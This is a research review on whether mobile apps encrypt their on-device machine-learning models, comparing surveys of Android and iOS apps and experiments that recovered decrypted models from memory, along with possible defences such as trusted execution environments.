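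Even finding the AI apps is difficult. *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications* (2022) used keywords to identify 56,682 AI apps among about 7.3 million Android apps, less than 1%. *LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model to interpret the names of an app's components. It found 242% more AI apps than the keyword method, partly because it also looked for apps that send data to online AI services. An encryption survey that starts from keywords could miss many relevant apps, and those whose developers disguise their models are probably among the most likely to be missed.

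Recent papers on protecting models rely on older counts. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which proposes running language models inside a phone's TEE, cites an earlier study to say that most apps leave their models completely unprotected. Sun and colleagues (2020) found unprotected models in 41% of the machine-learning apps they examined, which is too few to support that claim. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defences, still uses surveys from 2018 to 2023 as examples of how to copy models from app files.

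### Android apps in 2018 and 2021

For *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2018), Xu, Liu and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded free apps in each of Google Play's 33 categories, 16,500 in all. They searched the apps' code for traces of known machine-learning frameworks and found 211 apps that used deep learning. They then searched those apps for model files from five popular frameworks and extracted 176 models from 71 apps.

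The researchers could establish the level of protection for 120 models. They classed 23 (19.2%) as encrypted, but they used the term loosely to include any model in a customised format that the framework's own software could not read. Another 24 were only obfuscated, meaning that the developer had removed readable text such as layer names, and the other 73 had neither protection.

The 19.2% also excludes the 140 deep-learning apps in which no models were found. Their developers may have hidden the models well or had the apps download them later. If many of those apps contained encrypted models, the true share was much higher.

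In *Smart at what cost?* (2021), Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues sampled 16,653 free Google Play apps in April 2021. They found machine-learning libraries in 377 apps and readable models in 342 of those (90.72%). Their software compared file names with a list of 69 known formats, then checked each file for a marker that its framework normally includes. The researchers acknowledge that the software discarded encrypted files, because encryption scrambles that marker.

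Almeida and colleagues attribute the other 35 apps (9%) to encryption, obfuscation or later downloading, without saying how many belong to each, so the share of apps that encrypted their models may be lower than 9%. They found no models among the extra files that Google Play delivers after installation, but they did not track downloads from developers' own servers. The share could also be higher than 9%, because an app with one readable model and four encrypted ones would count as readable.

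### iPhone apps in 2022

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,907 apps from Apple's App Store by September 2022 for *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*. Most were top-rated free apps. The researchers added others because their features, or the contents of their Android versions, suggested that they used on-device models. This helped them find more models but made the sample less typical of the store.

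The researchers identified models by their file extensions, then loaded each one and ran it on random data. They kept only the models that produced a prediction, which left 1,883 models in 334 apps. Core ML was the most common framework, with 638 of the 1,744 models whose framework they confirmed.

Hu and colleagues call Core ML models "gray-box", meaning that outsiders can read a model's structure but not its weights. Models without Apple's optional encryption are less protected than that, since Fritz AI found readable weights in compiled models, as did Agyemang and colleagues.

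The study does not report how many of the 638 models used Apple's encryption. Probably few or none did, because the researchers' selection process would likely have excluded encrypted models. An encrypted Core ML model can keep its usual folder name, so it would pass the first step, but it should then fail to load on a researcher's computer that could not obtain the key. The researchers acknowledge that encryption may have caused them to miss some models, and they asked experienced developers to search for protected models by hand.

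Researchers could probably count encrypted models directly in a large set of app packages, without decrypting any, by looking for the extra folder and file label that Pastuszak described.

### How the detection rule changes the result

Suppose that a set of apps contains 100 models. Developers have encrypted 30 of them, left 60 readable in standard formats, and stored 10 unencrypted in private formats that only their own apps can read. Suppose also that all 10 private files, but only 10 of the encrypted ones, have names that suggest a model. The true encryption rate is 30%, but three reasonable rules give very different results:

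| Rule | Models found | Counted as encrypted | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model must open in standard software | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| The file name must suggest a model, and random-looking contents count as encrypted | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Researchers find every model and count any they cannot read as encrypted | 100 | 40 | 40% |

Almeida et al. and Hu et al. used something close to the rule in the top row, which cannot detect encryption. Xu et al. counted unreadable models as encrypted, as in the bottom row, but didn't find every model, so their figure could be too high or too low.

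Sun and colleagues criticised the practice of treating unreadable files as encrypted because it produces many false positives. They measured each file's entropy instead, which shows how evenly the file uses the 256 possible values of a byte:

*H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the fraction of bytes with the value *i*. *H* reaches its maximum of 8 when all 256 values are equally common. Sun and colleagues classed a model as encrypted if its entropy was above 7.99. Good encryption produces bytes that look random, whereas ordinary weights tend to repeat some byte values more than others.

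This test is better but still imperfect. Compressed files can also score close to 8, and a very small encrypted file can fall below the threshold by chance, since 10,000 random bytes would score only about 7.98 on average.

Model files can be unreadable to a scan without being encrypted. In their study of Apple's own models, Agyemang and colleagues scanned 687 weight files for ordinary floating-point numbers and could not read 366 of them (53%) this way. They then read those files with software written for the particular formats and did not recognise encryption in any of them. Counting the unreadable files as encrypted would have suggested that Apple encrypted more than half.

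Duplicates can also skew the measured encryption rate. Only 318 of the 1,666 models that Almeida and colleagues extracted were distinct. If 100 apps contain the same free, unencrypted face detector, a count of files includes it 100 times, while an encrypted model that a company uses only in its own app counts once. A low overall encryption rate could therefore hide a much higher rate among the models worth stealing.

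### The same model on iPhone and Android

Hu and colleagues compared the models in the iPhone and Android versions of 334 apps. They found 332 models that were the same on both platforms, including 62 that used Core ML on the iPhone and TensorFlow Lite on Android. TensorFlow Lite is Google's model format for phones, and outsiders can easily read both the structure and the weights of an unprotected file.

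Converting a model between Core ML and an Android format leaves its learned weights essentially unchanged. If the developer encrypts the Core ML version but ships the Android version unencrypted, a thief can take the weights from the Android package, even if Apple's encryption works perfectly.

Hu and colleagues tested a related attack on ten Core ML models from apps that included PayPal and Merlin Bird ID. They used the readable Android version of each model to calculate small changes to pictures that would make it give a wrong answer, then tried the altered pictures on the iPhone version. The attack succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 72% on the Android models. An older method that relied on similar public models succeeded 34% of the time.

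The two copies didn't have to match exactly. The attack worked on Merlin even though its iPhone model was one version newer than its Android model. Hu and colleagues did not say that any of the ten used Apple's encryption, but encryption would have made little difference because the attack did not require the iPhone model's weights.

Protection can be uneven in the other direction too. The researchers looked closely at 226 models from a sample of 62 iPhone apps and found that the Android versions of 24 of them (10.62%) had extra protection, such as obfuscation. One photo app, EnhanceFox, disguised its models on Android, while the researchers could recognise and load the iPhone versions. (A later passage in the paper describes almost the same percentage as the share of obfuscated models on iOS, but the detailed results attribute it to Android.)

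A developer who wants to keep a model secret therefore has to protect it on every platform where it ships. Google offers no equivalent of Core ML's encryption, so on Android the developer has to build their own protection or keep the model off the phone. In Hu and colleagues' sample, the Android apps used a cloud service in place of 34 of the 226 models. This removes the need to protect those models on the phone, but the researchers attribute the choice mainly to convenience and to differences between Android phones.

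### Why so many models may be unencrypted

The surveys are better evidence of what the apps contain than of why developers left their models readable. The two vendors told Sun and colleagues that they had no practical way to protect their models, which is the closest thing to direct testimony about the reasons.

The best-supported explanation is that many models are not secret, so the developers who use them have little reason to hide them. Almeida and colleagues concluded from the duplicate models they found that developers often use free, ready-made ones. Even among the distinct models, 9.02% shared at least a fifth of their weights with another model. Hu and colleagues give the example of SSDOcr, a text-recognition model that appears in a parcel tracker, a staff-scheduling app and a ticket shop. The three apps probably got it from the same outside supplier.

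A model's supplier may have a reason to encrypt it, but Apple's system seems poorly suited to suppliers. Apple ties a model's key to the team that builds the app, and each of the supplier's customers is a different team. This could discourage suppliers from using the encryption, though nobody has measured whether it does.

File formats are probably another obstacle. Apple's encryption works only with Core ML. Of the iPhone app models whose framework Hu and colleagues confirmed, 37% used Core ML and 42% used TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite. *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on protecting models after release, reports that nearly half of all deep-learning apps over the preceding two years used TensorFlow Lite. Of the 332 models that Hu and colleagues found on both iPhone and Android, 270 used the same framework on both. A developer who wants a single file for both platforms can't use Apple's encryption,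 but the surveys don't show how many developers considered and rejected it.

The effort of encrypting a model was clearly a problem in 2018. Xu and colleagues knew of no framework that helped developers do it, so each developer had to write the code. Apple removed most of that work for Core ML in 2020, so effort should matter less on iPhones now. Without a count of encrypted Core ML models, there is no way to tell whether more developers started encrypting as a result.

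Dependence on Apple's key server may also put developers off, especially those who have read about its failures, but no survey has tested this. Hu and colleagues suggest that Android developers protect their models more because people regard Android as less secure than iOS. If iOS developers rely on Apple's reputation for security, some may not realise that Core ML leaves models unencrypted by default.

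Language models could change how often apps encrypt their models. *TZ-LLM* notes that developing one may cost millions of dollars, which gives its owner a strong reason to encrypt it. But many language models that run on phones are public, including the two phone versions of Google's Gemma 4, which Huang and colleagues cite. Encryption would mainly help a company that had retrained such a model on valuable private data. A useful survey of language model encryption would have to separate retrained models from unchanged public ones.

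## Experiments that recovered decrypted models from running programs

An encrypted model must be decrypted on the customer's device before it can run. Several research teams have tested whether someone who controls the device can copy the model at that point, and they recovered decrypted models from many programs. But almost all of the tests were on Android phones or desktop computers, and none involved a model encrypted by Core ML or Knox ML.

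### The first large experiment

In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese app stores. They found machine-learning models in 1,468 apps, of which 866 encrypted their models and 602 (41%) left them unprotected. In the Chinese stores, 819 of 1,290 machine-learning apps (63%) used encryption, compared with 47 of 178 (26%) on Google Play.

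The total of 1,468 is probably too low. When the researchers tested their detection software on 219 apps that they knew used machine learning, it missed 30, or 14%. The paper reports 6.8%, apparently the 30 misses divided by all 438 apps in the test, half of which did not use machine learning. The paper also reports that 77% of individual models were unprotected, but its figures, 4,254 out of 6,522, come to 65%.

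Sun and colleagues based their extraction experiment on the assumption, stated in their talk slides, that an app has to decrypt an encrypted model in memory before using it. To test this, they installed apps on their own devices and used an instrumentation tool, which adds code to a running app to observe its internal behavior. On Android, this usually requires a rooted phone or a modified copy of the app. They used each app until it ran its model, then searched the app's memory for a readable copy of the model.

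The encryption was the work of the app's developer or the company that supplied the model, and Android itself had no part in it.

### How often it worked

According to the abstract, the researchers extracted models from 66% of the apps that used protection. The detailed results give a lower figure. The researchers selected 82 apps, got the machine-learning feature to run in 29 of them and recovered models from 18:

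*18 ÷ 29 = 62% of the apps whose models ran*

*18 ÷ 82 = 22% of the apps selected*

Neither percentage is a good estimate of how many encrypted models a thief could obtain. The 22% is too low, because most of the failures were unrelated to encryption. Many of the Chinese apps were for loans or banking and did not run their models until the user had registered with a local phone number or bank account. Three of the 82 apps should not have been in the sample, because two did not use encryption and one did not use machine learning.

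The 62% success rate could be too high, because the researchers prioritized apps whose models looked easy to extract, or too low, because they deliberately used simple tools and allowed only about two hours per app. Eleven of the 18 successes involved models from SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face-recognition software. All three attempts on apps built with NCNN, a framework from Tencent, failed.

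Many more than 18 apps were affected, because suppliers sell the same encrypted model to many developers. Sun and colleagues found the models they had recovered, with the same protection, in 347 apps. They reported this as 43% of the protected apps, although 347 out of 866 is 40%. They did not repeat the extraction in the other 329 apps, but identical encrypted files must contain identical models.

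The paper lists 15 of the recovered models. For 12 of them, the plaintext was still in memory when the app had finished with the model and was about to free that memory, so an attacker didn't need to catch the brief moment of decryption.

The evidence is weaker for a few of the 15 models. Three were in formats the researchers could not identify, so they assumed a block of memory was the model if it was the same size as the encrypted file. Another came from a malware detector whose developer had encrypted the model's inputs but not the model file. The researchers recovered those inputs too, which made the model usable.

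Some developers added further layers of encryption. One loan app encrypted each model, packed the encrypted files into an archive and then encrypted the archive. A text-recognition kit encrypted both its model and the code that ran it. The researchers found readable models in memory in both cases, because every layer must be decrypted before the model can run.

### What the failures mean

Sun and colleagues could not extract the models from 11 apps that ran them, and they attributed this to the limits of their own tools. A better tool might have recovered some of these models. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) overstates this result when it cites the study as finding that techniques for blocking this kind of analysis protected about a third of the models.

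*THEMIS* later tried the same approach on several real apps with encrypted models, also with mixed results. Some attempts produced invalid models because the apps used unfamiliar decryption routines and the researchers' tool read memory that the app had not yet filled. Other attempts recovered a model without the description of its inputs and outputs, so the researchers could not use it directly, although a patient thief might be able to reconstruct the description.

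### Weights in the graphics processor's memory

Extraction also has legitimate uses. If a self-driving car misreads a road sign, an investigator may need to examine the exact model in that car, because the model may have changed since the car left the factory. The manufacturer may have encrypted the stored copy or may not cooperate. Oygenblik and colleagues designed their method for such cases.

Their method starts from memory images, which are copies of everything in a computer's memory at one moment. The investigator needs an image of the machine's entire main memory and another of the graphics processor's memory, which is more access than Sun and colleagues had, but doesn't have to add code to the program that runs the model.

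The researchers tested five neural networks on three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most widely used machine-learning frameworks, making 30 models in all. The test computer ran Linux and had an Nvidia graphics card. They took the images 10 to 120 seconds after testing each model, then recovered every layer and weight of all 30 models, the largest of which had 94.6 million weights. When they loaded the recovered models on a second computer, each was exactly as accurate as the original.

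The weights were usually in the graphics card's memory, while main memory held the information needed to interpret them. For example, the first layer of one image model has a block of weights with four dimensions:

*3 × 3 × 3 × 32 = 864 weights*

Main memory contained the layer's name, these dimensions and the address of the weights. The graphics memory contained only the weights, as a row of numbers with nothing marking the boundaries between layers. An investigator with only the graphics memory might not be able to put the weights in order, and one with only main memory would have a description of the model but lack most of its content.

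Encryption that protects only the app's main memory would therefore leave the most valuable copy unprotected. Recovery took between one and eleven minutes for the PyTorch models but up to six hours for the TensorFlow models, because TensorFlow's internal records are harder to follow.

The researchers do not describe encrypting any of the 30 models. The experiment is good evidence that a loaded model can be recovered in full, but it did not test any particular encryption scheme. The researchers did not try the method on an Android phone, though they note that investigators can take memory images of those too.

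### Language models

In the follow-up study *Achieving Zen*, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026) recovered all 21 models they tested from memory images. One was Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, so the method can handle large language models. The test machine was again a Linux desktop, this time with a professional Nvidia card.

Developers often add their own layers to a public model, and the weights of those layers are useless without the code that runs them. The first study had left this problem unsolved. In the follow-up, the researchers recovered the code from memory too. They identified the public model the developer had started from and added the developer's changes to a fresh copy of it.

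The recovered image models matched the originals in accuracy. The check on the Llama models was weaker, because Meta has not released their training data. The researchers gave each recovered model 100 samples of text and judged by hand whether its output was reasonable, a test that might miss small errors in the weights.

Oygenblik and colleagues say that encrypting the stored files makes no difference to their method, because models and their code "exist decrypted in memory" once loaded. This is a premise of the study, whose evaluation describes no encryption scheme. The researchers also assume that the hardware does not encrypt memory in a way that would prevent them from capturing a memory image.

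No published experiment seems to have recovered an encrypted language model from a phone. *TZ-LLM* treats this as a real threat because owners can jailbreak their phones, but its evidence that attackers can take decrypted weights from memory comes from Sun and colleagues. That study recovered small image and face models, most of them under 4 MB. A language model is hundreds or thousands of times larger, so copying it would be slower and easier to notice, but its weights would still be in memory.

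### Running the model through the app's own code

An attacker who only wants a model's outputs doesn't need to extract its weights. Ren, Zuo and colleagues, in *DeMistify* (2024), automated this approach for Android apps. Their software finds the code in an app that runs the model, then calls it with inputs the attacker chooses. Pastuszak later did much the same by hand with an encrypted Core ML model.

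The researchers started with 427,471 free apps from Google Play and narrowed them down to 1,511 with working machine-learning features. They installed these on an instrumented Pixel 2 phone, and for 1,250 of the apps (83%) their software got the same results as the app. Some commercial models check for a valid licence before they run, but this did little to stop the attacker, who was using an app that had one.

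The success rate was lower for apps with encrypted models, at 38 out of 85 (45%). The encryption in these apps was again the developer's or supplier's own. Other results make it doubtful that encryption caused the lower rate. The software succeeded with only 68% of the apps whose models had no protection, compared with 92% of those that used custom file formats. The researchers also examined 50 failures by hand and did not attribute any to encryption, mostly blaming the limits of their analysis tools. The sample of encrypted apps was small and many of them may share a supplier, so the 45% could largely reflect which software kits they used.

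Ren and colleagues also showed how an attacker with unlimited access to a model's answers can fool it. They chose an app that estimates whether a person in a photo is smiling, and used its answers to train an imitation of the model. They then altered photos to fool the imitation and tried them on the original. When the imitation was trained on 3,000 photos, 11% of the altered photos fooled the original model, and when it was trained on 24,000, 42% did.

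The main experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Access | Encryption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Instrumentation of Android apps on the researchers' own devices | The app's or the model supplier's | Models from 18 of the 29 apps that ran them |
| Oygenblik and colleagues (2024) | Images of all main memory and graphics memory on a Linux desktop | None described | 30 of 30 models, with unchanged accuracy |
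| Oygenblik and colleagues (2026) | Memory images from a Linux desktop | None described | 21 of 21 models, including Llama 3 |
| Ren and colleagues | Instrumentation of Android apps on a Pixel 2 | The app's or the model supplier's | Use of the model, without the weights, in 38 of 85 apps with encrypted models |

### What carries over to Core ML

The central finding should apply to Core ML, because Apple's kernel source shows that the system puts decrypted pages into the memory of the process that loads the model. After that, it makes no difference whether Apple or the app's developer encrypted the model.

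That memory is harder to access on an iPhone, which an attacker would normally have to jailbreak first. Copying the phone's entire memory would require control of the kernel.

Core ML also gives an attacker less to find inside the app. Many of the Android apps contained their own decryption code, so an attacker could watch it run and perhaps learn the key. The same approach would probably not reveal a Core ML model's key, because the app does not appear to receive it. With Knox ML, which used a separate service, it would not have exposed the weights either.

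The desktop tools would need major changes to work on Core ML, because they rely on the internal records of Python, TensorFlow and PyTorch, and Apple's equivalent records are not public. But the decrypted pages should have the same layout as the compiled model's files, and outsiders already understand much of that layout from unencrypted models.

The results on graphics memory apply only partly to iPhones and recent Macs. The processors in these devices share their memory, so a separate image of graphics memory may not be necessary, but nobody appears to have published where Core ML puts any rearranged copies of the weights.

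The success rates for Android apps do not apply to Core ML. Results varied between Android apps because developers and suppliers protected their models in different ways. All apps that use Core ML's encryption rely on the same mechanism, so a method that worked on one would probably work on most others running the same version of iOS. Apple could also block the method for all of them with one update.

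The closest recent experiment on iOS altered a stored file and did not test what an attacker can recover from memory. On a test device running iOS 26.1, Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in an unencrypted weight file belonging to one of Apple's own models. This reversed the model's choice for seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie for the eighth. An attacker who can write to an unencrypted model can therefore tamper with it as well as copy it.

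### Possible defences

Developers can disguise a model's layout so that a thief who copies it from memory can't easily tell what it is. Some of the failures in *THEMIS* suggest that this defeats simple tools, but it may not defeat more capable ones. In *NeuroScope* (2025), Wu, Zou and colleagues took a program produced by a closed-source compiler and reconstructed the neural network in it by observing the network as it ran. Developers also have to redo the disguise once someone has figured it out. Renaming the parts of an app's code gave even less protection against Ren and colleagues' software, which succeeded with 88% of the apps that did this and 76% of those that did not.

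An app can also refuse to run on a jailbroken or rooted phone. This keeps out casual attackers and sometimes researchers. *LM-Scout* (2025), a study of Android apps that use language models, skipped 11 apps that checked for rooting or tampering because bypassing the checks was not trivial. It also reports that such defences were less common in these apps than in other categories. But someone who controls the operating system can often control the information the check relies on. A check by the platform's key server, like the one Samsung used for Knox ML, is stronger.

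An app could avoid holding a complete decrypted model in memory by decrypting one part at a time and erasing it before decrypting the next. With 20 equal parts, a single memory image would capture 5% of the weights. An attacker who kept reading memory would still see all 20 parts during one prediction, and the app would have to decrypt the whole model again for every prediction. Core ML also decrypts models in pieces, but Apple's kernel code does not erase each piece after use, so most of the model could be in memory at once.

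Running the model inside a TEE is the only one of these defences that keeps the plaintext out of the attacker's reach. Oygenblik and colleagues acknowledge that their method would work against a TEE only if someone managed to copy the protected memory. The main difficulty is speed. Sun and colleagues found that 54% of machine-learning apps used the graphics processor, which software inside a phone's TEE cannot easily use. *TZ-LLM* proposes a way to run language models in TrustZone, and uses an 8-bit version of Llama 3 to illustrate the extra time and memory that a simple design would need. Even a fast TEE would not stop the kind of reuse that Ren and colleagues demonstrated.
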